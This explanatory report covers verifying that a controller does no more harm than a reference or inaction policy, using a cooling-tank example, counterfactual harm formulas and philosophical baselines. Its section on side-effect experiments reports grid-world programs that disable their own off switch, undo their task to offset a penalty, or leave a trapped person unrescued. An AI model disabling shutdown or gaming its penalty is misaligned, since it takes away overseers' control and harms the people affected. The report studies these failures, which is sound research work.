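# Verifying that a controller does less harm than a reference or inaction policy

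## The claim, and a small example to test it on

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads measurements and chooses actions to keep a process within bounds. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the software that sets how fast a computer sends data into a network. Verifying a controller means establishing, by proof, calculation or test, that it meets a stated requirement. Engineers mostly state safety requirements as fixed limits, such as keeping the water below the rim of a tank or keeping two aircraft a set distance apart. A comparative requirement is instead defined relative to another policy, where a policy is any rule for choosing actions from the measurements so far. The controller must do no more harm than this reference policy would have done in its place. A reference policy that represents doing nothing is called an inaction policy.

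A fixed limit is easier to check than a comparison with another policy, and if some policy can meet the limit, there is usually little reason to ask for less. The comparison becomes useful when no policy can meet it. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes this problem in testing network controllers that learn by trial and error. Earlier testing tools looked for the network conditions in which such a controller scored lowest, and often found outages in which nothing could have worked. Hè and her co-authors instead look for the conditions in which the controller falls furthest behind the best of several established methods. In the scenarios they found, three controllers lost between 43% and 64% of the achievable performance.

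The comparison is also natural when a new system would replace an old one. In the same paper, the operator of a datacentre network considers replacing BBR, its current method for regulating data flow, with a learned controller named Sage. Sage does better on average, but the average doesn't show how it performs on a fast link that occasionally loses a packet. There, BBR keeps the link nearly full, while Sage backs off sharply and delivers 94% less.

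Regulators have written comparisons of this kind into law. A French decree of 2017 requires the overall safety of every new or modified metro, tram or similar system to be at least equal to the existing level or to that of comparable systems. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for such transport, explains how to show this. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The second requirement is a sensible addition because a comparison with a poor reference is easy to pass.

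### Runs and what two runs can share

A controller and its environment form a loop. Each action changes the environment, which affects the next measurement. For example, a computer that sends data faster lengthens the queues in the network and then measures longer delays. A run is one complete history of the controller and its environment.

Because of the loop, two policies that have taken different actions face different measurements. Feeding the reference the measurements from the controller's run therefore doesn't show what would have happened under the reference, which needs its own run. The two runs can share the exogenous input, meaning the disturbances and chance events that neither policy influences. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri et al., 2022) gives the example of a cloud operator who decides which physical machine will host a customer's job.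 To a first approximation, that decision doesn't affect which jobs customers will request tomorrow. Anyone who knows how the rest of the system works can therefore replay a recorded sequence of requests under any policy, including one that nobody has ever used.

A requirement such as "the tank never overflows" is a trace property, meaning that each run can be judged on its own. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the example of a robot crossing a floor. One run shows whether the robot reached its goal, but not whether it took the shortest route, because that depends on the other routes that were open to it. A requirement that relates two or more runs or systems is a relational property, or hyperproperty. "The tank never overflows unless it would have overflowed anyway" is a 2-hyperproperty, in the terms of *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), because judging it takes two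 runs, one from the controller and one from the reference.

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) traces noninterference, one of the earliest relational requirements, to work on computer security from 1982. Noninterference requires that a low-clearance observer see exactly what they would have seen if a high-clearance user had done nothing. The requirement in this report is similar, but it compares harm instead of what an observer sees. Noninterference is also too strict for a controller, because it forbids any difference, and a controller that made no difference would be pointless.

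### A tank in five scenarios

A tank supplies cooling water to a machine. Water flows in, and a valve lets out the excess. Harm means that the tank overflows or the machine overheats from lack of cooling. The operators have an old controller for the valve and are considering a new one. They could also leave the valve where it is, or shut down the installation, which would stop the inflow but also the cooling.

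Only five external scenarios are possible in this example. On a calm day, nothing unusual happens. In a slow rise, the inflow increases gradually and either controller opens the valve in time. In a surge, the inflow rises faster than the valve can open. In a voltage dip, the power supply drops briefly. The old controller keeps running, but the new one restarts with the valve closed and the tank overflows. Under a heat load, the machine runs hot and needs its water. The scenarios and their probabilities are invented for illustration.

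| Scenario | Probability | Valve left alone | Old controller | New controller | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.60 | no harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Slow rise | 0.25 | harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Surge | 0.05 | harm | harm | harm | no harm |
| Voltage dip | 0.03 | no harm | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Heat load | 0.07 | no harm | no harm | no harm | harm |
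| Total probability of harm | | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Each row is one exogenous input and each harm column is one policy, so each cell in those columns shows the harm from one run. Each of the four policies causes harm on at least one input, so a requirement of zero harm would reject them all and wouldn't help the site choose among them.

The table is also a very small structural causal model, which is a set of equations that fix every variable from its causes and from random inputs. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses models of this kind to define what it means for an action to harm someone. Here the scenario is the random input, the policy is a second cause, and the two together determine whether harm occurs. This lets us answer what-if questions. Suppose the new controller was running and the tank overflowed during a voltage dip. To find out what would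 have happened with the valve left alone, we stay in the same row and switch to the column for that policy, which shows no harm. Asking what happens in general with the valve left alone is a different question, which uses all five rows and gives a 0.30 probability of harm.

We seldom know the probability of every event in a real environment. We might know the probability of a storm, for example, but not the probability that a factory upstream will release its water today. The usual model for such a mixture is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, choices of action in each state, and known probabilities for what follows each choice. A scheduler is a rule that settles every choice the model leaves open. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) defines schedulers so that they may use the whole history and may also flip coins. In many textbooks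 the controller makes the choices. When we compare two finished policies, however, the policies have no choices left to make, and the open ones are mostly the environment's, such as whether the factory releases its water. A claim that holds under every scheduler therefore holds however the factory behaves. The tank table has no open choices, so one column of probabilities is enough.

### Three claims about the same two policies

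"The new controller does less harm than leaving the valve alone" can mean at least three things. Let C be the harm under the controller and R the harm under the reference, given the same exogenous input.

- The every-run claim: there is no exogenous input on which C occurs and R does not.
- The total-harm claim: the probability of C is at most the probability of R.
- The bound on induced harm: the probability that C occurs and R does not is at most some limit, set in advance.

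Induced harm is harm that occurs under the controller on inputs where the reference would have caused none. Prevented harm is harm that the reference would have caused and the controller does not.

When the new controller is compared row by row with the reference, "valve left alone", the total-harm claim passes, at 0.08 for the controller against 0.30 for the reference. The every-run claim fails because, during the voltage dip, the new controller floods the site on a day when an untouched valve would have kept it dry. The induced harm is the probability of that one row, 0.03, which passes if the site's limit is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.01. The surge doesn't count against the controller in any of these comparisons, because the tank would have overflowed anyway.

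A little arithmetic ties the claims together. Harm that occurs under both policies appears in both totals and cancels, which leaves

P(C) − P(R) = induced harm − prevented harm.

For the tank, the difference in total harm is 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22, which equals induced harm minus prevented harm, 0.03 − 0.25. The total-harm claim therefore holds exactly when the controller prevents at least as much harm as it induces. If the every-run claim holds, induced harm is zero and the other two claims follow, but those two claims do not imply the every-run claim. The new controller could cause harm on calm days in up to 22 more runs out of every 100, and the total-harm claim would still hold.

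Whether that matters depends on who bears the harm. Richens and his co-authors give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, so the two are equal on total harm. But the first never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while 10% of patients given the second die when they would otherwise have recovered. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this fraction the harm rate of one action relative to another, and notes that it can be large even when the first of those actions has the better average outcome.

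However, the every-run claim can be too strict. Sinclair and his co-authors describe a sailor who must choose between two routes before knowing the wind. In an east wind, which has probability 0.49, the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. In a west wind, the first takes 50 and the second 51. The second route is much faster on average, at 26.5 units against 74.5, but it is one unit slower more than half the time. Rejecting it for that reason would be perverse. The tank table doesn't show this problem because it records harm only as a yes or a no.

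Existing rules mostly resemble the total-harm claim. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one criterion for automated cars, positive risk balance, which requires a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. The French rule for metros and trams is somewhere between the total-harm claim and the every-run claim, because it limits which prevented harms may offset which induced harms. Under the STRMTG guide, a builder may not make up for a shortfall on collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with gains on individual ones, such as collisions with pedestrians. The builder also may not take credit for passengers who give up their cars for the new line, since that would let a mediocre tram pass because roads are dangerous.

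### The order of the work

The reference has to come first because the verdict can depend on it. The new controller does less total harm than an untouched valve but more than the old controller, whose total is 0.05. The next step is to define harm relative to that reference. The table treats a spill and an overheated machine as the same harm, so a site that cared more about one of them would need a different table.

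Both systems must also be compared in the same environment, and the claim must state which one. For example, the claim that a vehicle is "as safe as a human driver" is incomplete without the roads and weather it applies to. UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's regulation 2022/1426, two earlier sets of rules for automated vehicles, both use human driving as their baseline. But *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that only the European act ties its criteria for acceptable risk to the conditions each system is built for.

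The three claims call for different tools. For total harm, an analyst can compute the two probabilities separately and then compare them. Gerlach and her co-authors show that this often keeps the computation manageable even when the model leaves some choices open. The every-run claim and the bound on induced harm both require comparing the two systems on each input. For induced harm, this is harder on a real tank than in the table, because only one controller operates the valve at a time. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) stresses that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, and that even a perfectly executed randomised experiment yields only bounds on how often they differ. The table gives an induced harm of 0.03, whereas the two totals alone, 0.08 and 0.30, show only that it lies between 0 and 0.08.

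## Choosing the reference: what it means for a running system to do nothing

A controller that adjusts a valve every second has no obvious resting state, unlike a lamp or a parked car. If it stops sending signals, the valve does whatever its maker designed it to do when no signal arrives. The heading "valve left alone" in the tank table therefore doesn't fully specify what happens to the valve. Someone has to design the inaction policy like any other policy, and different designs cause different amounts of harm.

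### Five policies that pass for doing nothing

Suppose the controller has the valve half open at noon and is supposed to do nothing from then on. It could stop sending commands. Some valves would then stay where they are, while others have a spring that would drive them fully open or fully shut. The controller could instead keep repeating its last command, which would hold the valve half open even against a spring. Doing nothing could also mean shutting down the installation or handing over to a person. After a handover, the outcome depends on who is in the control room and how fast they react. "Nothing" could also mean that the controller was never installed, in which case the old controller on this site would still be working the valve.

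Research on side effects, meaning the damage a machine does on the way to its goal, has used more than one of these definitions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, who took inaction to mean that nobody ever turns the system on. The paper itself uses a "no-op", a special action with the same effect as switching the system off for one time step. The two definitions can lead to different outcomes because the mere presence of a system can influence its surroundings, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out. For example, operators who know that a tank has a controller may look at the gauge less often, even on a day when the controller does nothing.

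Whether the new controller, whose total harm is 0.08, does less harm than the reference depends on which reference is chosen. The table below compares the controller with three references, using the scenarios and probabilities given earlier.

| Reference | Total harm under the reference | Harm induced by the new controller | Harm prevented by the new controller | Total-harm claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
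| Valve left alone | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.25 | passes |
| Old controller | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | fails |
| Full shutdown | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | fails |

An engineer could defend any of the three as "what happens if we do nothing". The valve stays where it is if the machine does not act, and the old controller keeps running if nobody buys a new one. Shutdown is what many plants do when they no longer trust their controls.

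The reference also changes which floods count. The surge counts against the new controller when the reference is shutdown, because shutdown would have kept the site dry, but it doesn't count when the reference is the untouched valve or the old controller. If the limit on induced harm is 0.05, the new controller passes against the old one, with an induced harm of 0.03, although it fails the total-harm claim against the same reference.

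### What philosophers count as doing nothing

Philosophers who try to define harm face the same choice. On the most popular account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* discusses a well-known problem case in which a man named Knight loses his temper and chokes a philosopher. Knight has been taking anger management, and if he hadn't applied what he learned there, he would have dismembered his victim instead. Without the choking the victim would have been worse off, so on the popular account the choking did no harm, which is absurd. Someone could excuse a dangerous controller in the same way, by comparing it with the even more dangerous one they would otherwise have bought.

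Immerman's remedy is to compare the act with doing nothing to the person. Knight's victim would have been better off if Knight had left him alone, so the choking was a harm. He defends this "worse than nothing" account with three conditions on a good baseline:

- It should hold external factors constant. A treatment that slows a disease doesn't harm the patient just because the patient keeps getting worse.
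- It should put something neutral in the place of the act.
- It should allow for harm that someone was obliged to do. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler does the right thing, and still harms the dog.

Engineers already meet the first condition when they give both policies the same exogenous input. The second is harder to meet for a running system. Immerman notes that almost everything a person does affects others slightly, since even breathing uses a little of the oxygen in a shared room. "Doing nothing" could therefore mean doing virtually nothing or neither harming nor benefiting, and he doesn't decide between them. He does specify that the comparison covers the period in which the person acted. For a controller, that period could be a single adjustment of the valve or twenty years of service.

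The account also has an awkward consequence for anything whose job is to look after something. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman considers a man who adopts a dog and neglects it. Neglecting the dog is a way of doing nothing to it, so on Immerman's account the neglect isn't a harm. He accepts this, and adds that failing to benefit can still be very wrong. The equivalent for the tank is a controller that never moves the valve. In a slow rise the site floods, yet the controller counts as harmless when compared with an untouched valve, even though it never did its job.

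Another approach looks at how a bad outcome came about. Purves (2019), in *Harming as making worse off*, keeps the comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but counts an event as a harm only if it made the person badly off and didn't merely allow it. This requires a test to distinguish making from allowing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, describes the distinction as the difference between "because he did" and "because he didn't". He illustrates it with a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one story, a person pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the other, it is already rolling, and the person doesn't put a rock in its way.

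Bennett's test counts the ways the person could have moved. Only a few possible movements would have pushed the vehicle, so the push is something the person did. Nearly all possible movements would have left the rock where it was, so the second crash happened because of something the person didn't do. The test appeals to engineers because it requires only a list of possible movements, with no view about what is normal or expected.

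Unfortunately, Bennett's account gives odd answers for things that move. In *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, Pruss (2020) gives the example of someone moving at more than half their top speed. Bennett's account counts this as a way of not doing something, because velocities above half speed take up most of the space of velocities open to that person (seven-eighths of it, if they can move in three dimensions).

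The verdict can similarly depend on the size of a valve. Suppose a valve can pass 0 to 100 litres a second, the tank floods at any setting below 60, and the controller chooses 40. Most of the available settings would also have led to a flood, so the controller counts as having merely allowed it. If a larger valve could pass up to 200 litres a second, choosing 40 would lead to the same flood, but only 30% of the settings would do so, and the controller would count as having made it happen.

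It may be better to stop looking for one correct meaning of doing nothing. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, argues that comparisons with what would have happened depend on context. Others go further and treat harm as a relation between two acts, so that choking someone is harmful compared with leaving him alone but harmless compared with dismembering him. Immerman objects that almost any act then counts as a harm against some alternative. For example, giving a needy person a hundred dollars would be harmful compared with giving two hundred. This objection has force against a theory of blame. But a verification claim already compares two named policies, and the objection is a good reason to state both of them explicitly.

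### From the start, or at every step

After the engineers have agreed on an inaction policy, they still have to decide when it takes over. For example, "hold the valve where it is" keeps the valve at its initial setting if the policy takes over at midnight, before the controller has touched anything, but keeps it nearly closed if the policy takes over at noon, after the controller has moved it there.

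Lindner and his co-authors state the two standard answers in a compact form. They are writing about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. To discourage side effects, the designer subtracts a penalty from that reward:

reward received = specified reward − λ · d(sₜ, b)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, b is the baseline state used for comparison, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets how heavily the difference weighs against the task. Their two baselines are

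whole-run: b = T(sₜ | s₀, inaction policy)

stepwise: b = T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, inaction policy)

where T is the probability distribution of the state at time t, given the state in which the inaction policy took over. In the whole-run baseline it takes over in the starting state s₀ and acts throughout, in a separate run of its own. In the stepwise baseline it takes over in sₜ₋₁, the state that the controller itself had reached one step earlier. For the water level at noon, the whole-run baseline is the level if nobody had touched the valve since midnight. The stepwise baseline is the level if the controller had skipped only its latest adjustment.

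A one-step comparison misses delayed damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a machine that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so the comparison finds no difference. By the time the vase falls off the end, its presence on the belt has become part of the baseline. Their solution, called an inaction rollout, is to follow two branches under the inaction policy, one starting after the machine's action and the other after a no-op. The vase breaks only in the first branch.

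The same idea applies to the probability of harm. Let V be the probability that harm occurs at some point if the reference takes over now and stays in control. The controller passes the stepwise test if none of its actions raises V above what it would have been had the reference acted in that step. The whole-run test compares only the probability of harm with the controller in control throughout and the value of V at the start.

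### What went wrong in the side-effect experiments

Krakovna and her co-authors built small grid worlds, each designed to bring out one kind of bad behaviour. They included a third baseline, the starting state, which penalises any change from how things were when the machine was switched on.

Their first world is a sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer while the program walks to a goal square. The program can reach the goal in the same number of steps with or without knocking the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so a penalty based on that state gives the program a reason to stop the meal. They call this interference. In the second world, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, and the program earns its reward by lifting it off. Under the whole-run inaction baseline the vase would have broken,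 so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation. The program can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. This is offsetting, where the program undoes its own task so that the outcome matches inaction.

The learning program trained for 10,000 episodes in each world. It increasingly chose its moves based on what it had learned, and did so entirely for the last 1,000 episodes. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one. They also varied the distance measure d. One version measured how hard it was to return to the baseline state. Another, relative reachability, measured the average loss in the program's ability to reach other states. A third measured changes in how well the program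 could pursue other goals.

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | interferes under two of the three measures | behaves well |
| Whole-run inaction | behaves well | offsets under most versions of the measures |
| Stepwise inaction | behaves well | behaves well |

One measure avoided interference because nothing could restore the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the program did. Some whole-run penalties avoided offsetting because they counted only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase is reversible, so it added no penalty to undo.

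The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. Because the researchers kept the best of eight penalty strengths, a score of 0 means that none of the eight fixed the problem, while a good score shows only that at least one worked in a world of a few squares. The program also had a perfect simulator of what would have followed a no-op, which nobody has for a real plant. Without a penalty, the program scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the bad behaviour there came from the penalties that were supposed to prevent side effects.

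In another experiment, the program could disable its own off switch, which would otherwise end the episode before it reached the goal. Under the whole-run baseline, the program disabled the switch when relative reachability or the other-goals measure penalised only losses. Penalising every difference prevented this, but also made it harder for the program to bring about changes people want.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but similar set-ups persist. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a grid world with a no-op action and a penalty for side effects. The program can smash vats, and in some layouts a person is trapped in one. In a simple layout with a trapped person, a program trained with the side-effect penalty but no incentive to help left 99.7% of the vats whole and rescued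 the person 0.3% of the time. Adding a reward term for the trapped person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. As with the neglected dog, a program can keep its side effects very low by leaving someone in a vat.

Outside grid worlds, the references used in 2026 tend to perform the task, like the established network methods and the competent human driver mentioned earlier.

### The car that excuses everything

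The inaction policy can be dangerous. Krakovna and her co-authors acknowledge this problem in their own method, using the example of a car on a winding road. A no-op at any moment would make the car leave the road and crash. Spilling coffee over the passengers is minor compared with a crash, so the program receives no penalty for it. They suggest a better reference, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define in a way that carries over to other tasks.

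Lindner and colleagues make the same point about highway driving and add that the whole-run baseline doesn't always help. If the program takes over from a human driver at full speed, doing nothing from the starting state already leads to a crash.

All three claims become worthless against such a reference, because even a controller that crashed every time would satisfy them. If the reference causes harm on every exogenous input, there is no input on which only the controller causes harm. The every-run claim therefore holds, induced harm is zero, and the total can't exceed 1.

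If the car starts out parked, the stepwise test can still be informative. V is close to zero while the car stands still with nobody driving. It jumps when the car pulls out into traffic, because a moving car with nobody steering will probably crash. That first move fails the test, and all the later steps pass. An analyst who looks only at the average step would miss the failure.

Lindner and his co-authors note that in a chaotic system any ordinary action, even moving about, can lead to a very different future, so a penalty on differences discourages every action equally. The every-run claim has a similar problem. A delivery van that leaves a minute earlier than the reference van meets different pedestrians all day. Its total risk may be unchanged, but on some input it will hit someone whom the reference van would have missed.

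### When the two baselines disagree

Suppose a third controller for the tank first closes the valve to build up a reserve of cooling water, then opens it wide before the evening inflow arrives. The reference leaves the valve where it stands. Following the reference from the start of the day would lead to harm with probability 0.3. Once the controller has closed the valve, the probability of harm is 0.9 if the valve is left alone and 0.1 if the controller continues as planned.

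The first move fails the stepwise test because it raises V from 0.3 to 0.9, but the controller passes the whole-run test, at 0.1 against 0.3. Both results are correct, because the whole-run result applies if the controller finishes what it began, and the stepwise result applies if the reference has to take over just after the move.

How much the second question matters depends on how often the controller drops out. Say that it fails immediately after closing the valve with probability q, and that the valve then stays closed. The total probability of harm is

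0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q,

which reaches the reference's 0.3 when q = 0.25. If the controller fails at that moment less than a quarter of the time, it still does less total harm than the untouched valve. The stepwise test in effect sets q to 1. That is far too pessimistic for a dependable machine, but reasonable for one that a supervisor may switch off at any moment.

Lindner and colleagues describe a household version taken from later work by Krakovna. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, then closes it behind itself because the wind would otherwise knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the robot for opening the door and gives it no credit for closing it. Closing the door is also offsetting, since the robot undoes an effect of its own action, but in this case the owner wants the robot to do so.

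Putting the vase back on the belt also raises V from 0 to 1, so it fails the stepwise test, as it should. The whole-run test accepts it because the vase would have broken anyway. Since the stepwise test also rejects the opened door and the whole-run test also accepts it, neither test separates the sensible plan from the perverse one. To separate them, Lindner and his co-authors propose that a robot should be free to undo what was only a means to the task, such as an open door, but not what the task was for, such as an unbroken vase. Neither baseline contains the information needed to make this distinction, and Lindner and his co-authors conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

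Immerman finds the same split in ordinary judgements about harm. In one of his examples, Batman gives Robin a set of golf clubs and is then persuaded to take them back. Batman's actions together leave Robin no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, but taking back the clubs deprives Robin of something that was briefly his. Immerman accepts both judgements, one about the whole sequence of actions and the other about the last action alone.

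In all of these cases, the stepwise test is stricter for total harm. This holds generally when the rollouts run to the end, because a controller whose moves never raise V can be proved to pass the whole-run comparison too. The reverse is false, and the 0.9 is a counterexample. An engineer should therefore prefer a stepwise pass when one is achievable. If the controller fails the stepwise test, the moves that raised V are worth examining, because a dropout would be most dangerous at those moments.

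### Which reference to use

A no-op is the easiest reference to state, and it suits a machine that starts from rest in surroundings that don't need it, such as the cleaning robot that Lindner and his co-authors mention. It suits almost no machine that flies, drives or regulates a flow. Where a no-op makes sense, passing the check shows that the machine adds no risk of its own, which may be all that a bystander wants to know.

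If an installation has an emergency stop, operators can switch to a safe stop at any time, so the stepwise question of what would happen if the reference took over now has practical consequences. But stopping isn't always safe, as the overheated machine in the tank example shows. It also ends the service, a loss that a comparison counting only floods and overheating leaves out. Where no emergency stop exists, experts can design a safe fallback policy, although Lindner and his co-authors warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

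The existing system is the natural reference for a replacement, because its owner usually has records of how it performs and the comparison matches the decision to be made. However, if the existing system is bad, a bad successor can pass the comparison, much as Knight's worse temper excused the choking. When the claim is a bound on induced harm, total harm can also grow over successive replacements. With a limit of 0.05, the tank's new controller is acceptable against the old one, even though total harm rises from 0.05 to 0.08. If the next replacement is compared with this one and again induces 0.03 while preventing nothing, total harm rises to 0.11, although both replacements met the limit.

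A standard of care, meaning what a competent and conscientious operator would do, avoids that decline because it doesn't move when the equipment changes. It also covers neglect. A competent operator would open the valve in a slow rise, so a controller that did nothing would fail. The closest baseline in the philosophical literature is one Immerman considers and rejects, on which people harm others if they leave them worse off than if they had done the moral minimum. He rejects it because, in the case of the dog and the rock, the parent had a duty to throw, so the baseline implies that the dog suffered no harm. An industrial standard can miss harm in the same way. If the site's manual tells operators to release excess water onto a neighbour's field, a controller that floods the field by following the manual does no harm relative to the standard.

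The most demanding reference is the best achievable performance. Hè and her co-authors approximate it with the best of several established methods, so it stays within reach of real systems. A reference chosen with hindsight can be impossible to match. In the tank example, someone who knew the scenario in advance could shut down for the surge, use the old controller on every other day, and never cause harm. Against that reference, the every-run claim is the same as the fixed limit of zero harm. A fairer reference is the best single policy that doesn't know the future, which among the four in the table is the old controller.

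Each of these references can mislead in a different way, so it is sensible to report several and to choose them before seeing the results. Each needs a full description, including the state in which it takes over and what the equipment does when signals stop. If the controller passes against all of them, the choice among them doesn't affect the verdict. If the verdicts differ, readers can see which comparison the claim depends on. A seller who published only the first row of the tank's results could truthfully say that the new controller causes 73% less harm than leaving the valve alone. The second row matters more for a site that already has the old controller, because it shows that the new one causes 60% more harm than the old one.

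## Defining harm relative to the reference

After choosing a reference, we still have to decide how to score the controller against it. A yes or no, as in the tank table, is enough for flooding, but delays, injuries and repair bills need a measure of how severe they are.

The usual starting point is the counterfactual comparative account, the popular view that Immerman set out to repair. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem answers five objections, two of which matter for controllers. One is that the account seems to count every failure to help as a harm. The other is that it seems not to count damage as harm when something else was about to cause it anyway.

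### A formula for harm

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson turn the account into a number. Suppose an agent took action a in circumstances x, and outcome y followed. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that could have followed instead. The terms are:

- ā is the default action, which serves as the comparison. For a controller, a is the policy in charge during the run and ā is the reference policy.
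- U is the utility, a number for how good things are for the person concerned. It can depend on the action and the circumstances as well as the outcome.
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that y* would have followed the default action, given what actually happened. To find it, an analyst uses the observed run to narrow down the exogenous input, then switches the action in the causal model and works out the new outcome.
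- The maximum with zero keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. Without it, cases in which she would have been worse off would cancel them.

Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

For the tank, let U be 1 for no harm and 0 for harm, with "valve left alone" as the default. Suppose the new controller was running overnight, the site flooded, and nobody knows why. Only the surge (0.05) and the voltage dip (0.03) lead to a flood under this controller, so the probability that the dip caused the flood is 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. An untouched valve would have kept the site dry in the dip but not in the surge, so the harm is 0.375. The harm rises to 1 if the power log then shows a dip and falls to 0 if it doesn't.

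The expected harm before any run is the average of h over the possible outcomes. A calm night contributes nothing and a flood contributes 0.08 × 0.375 = 0.03, which is the induced harm listed in the tank table.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Both treatments described earlier have an 80% recovery rate, compared with 50% for untreated patients. To calculate the harm, Richens and his co-authors describe each patient by three independent hidden traits. Half of patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if they are robust or not resistant, which has probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A patient on treatment 2 recovers if they are not allergic, which also has probability 0.8.

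A treatment harms a patient only if the patient dies on it and would have recovered without it. Only patients who aren't robust die on Treatment 1, and they would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills allergic patients whether or not they are robust. Since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of all patients are both allergic and robust, its expected harm is 0.1.

The first result is secure because treatment 1 never makes anyone worse. The second, 0.1, depends on the causal model's assumption that the traits are independent. If only robust patients had the allergy, the expected harm would be 0.2, and if no robust patient had it, the harm would be 0. The recovery rates would be the same in every case, so counting recoveries in a trial wouldn't show which case is true.

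### Harm, benefit and the difference in totals

Theorem 1 in the same paper links harm and benefit to ordinary averages:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = expected benefit − expected harm.

The proof is short. For any two numbers u and v,

max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v,

because at least one of the two maxima is zero and the other supplies the difference with the right sign. Let u be the utility under the action and v the utility under the default, for the same exogenous input. On that input, benefit minus harm is then u − v. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so averaging over all inputs gives the theorem. The proof doesn't depend on how the outcomes under the two actions are linked, so the theorem holds whichever patients have the allergy.

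Treatment 1 has benefit 0.3 and harm 0, while treatment 2 has benefit 0.4 and harm 0.1. For both, benefit minus harm equals the gain in recovery, 0.8 − 0.5. For the tank, the theorem gives the identity from the first section with the signs reversed, because utility counts dry sites and the identity counts harm. Against the untouched valve, 0.03 − 0.25 again equals 0.08 − 0.30.

The theorem also covers harm that comes in degrees, which is useful in the case of the sailor who had to choose a route before knowing the wind. Suppose the first route is the default and each unit of time lost counts as one unit of harm. The second route is 1 unit slower with probability 0.51 and 99 units faster with probability 0.49. Its expected harm is therefore 0.51 and its expected benefit is 48.51, so it saves 48 units on average. This route fails the every-run claim, but it would satisfy a limit of one unit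 on expected harm.

Adding the same amount to harm and benefit leaves the average unchanged, so anyone who cares only about the average is indifferent to harm. Richens and his co-authors propose maximising a penalised utility instead:

V = U − λh,

where λ is the harm aversion. With λ = 0, one unit of benefit makes up for one unit of harm. In general it takes 1 + λ units.

In the tank example, suppose the old controller is no longer available and the site must choose between the new controller and full shutdown. The default is still the untouched valve. The new controller scores 0.92 − 0.03λ. Shutdown scores 0.93 − 0.07λ, because during a heat load it overheats a machine that the untouched valve would have kept cool. Shutdown is better when λ = 0, but the new controller is better once λ exceeds 0.25.

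*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes the same argument among doctors and statisticians about precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever a treatment's average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl want harm to weigh more than benefit, which amounts to setting λ above zero. The standard rule resembles the total-harm claim, and Mueller and Pearl's position is closer to a bound on induced harm.

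### Why scores based on outcomes can fail

Most learning programs maximise a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that actually followed. Richens and his co-authors call this kind of score a factual objective because an analyst can compute it from data without a causal model. They prove that no factual objective reliably avoids needless harm.

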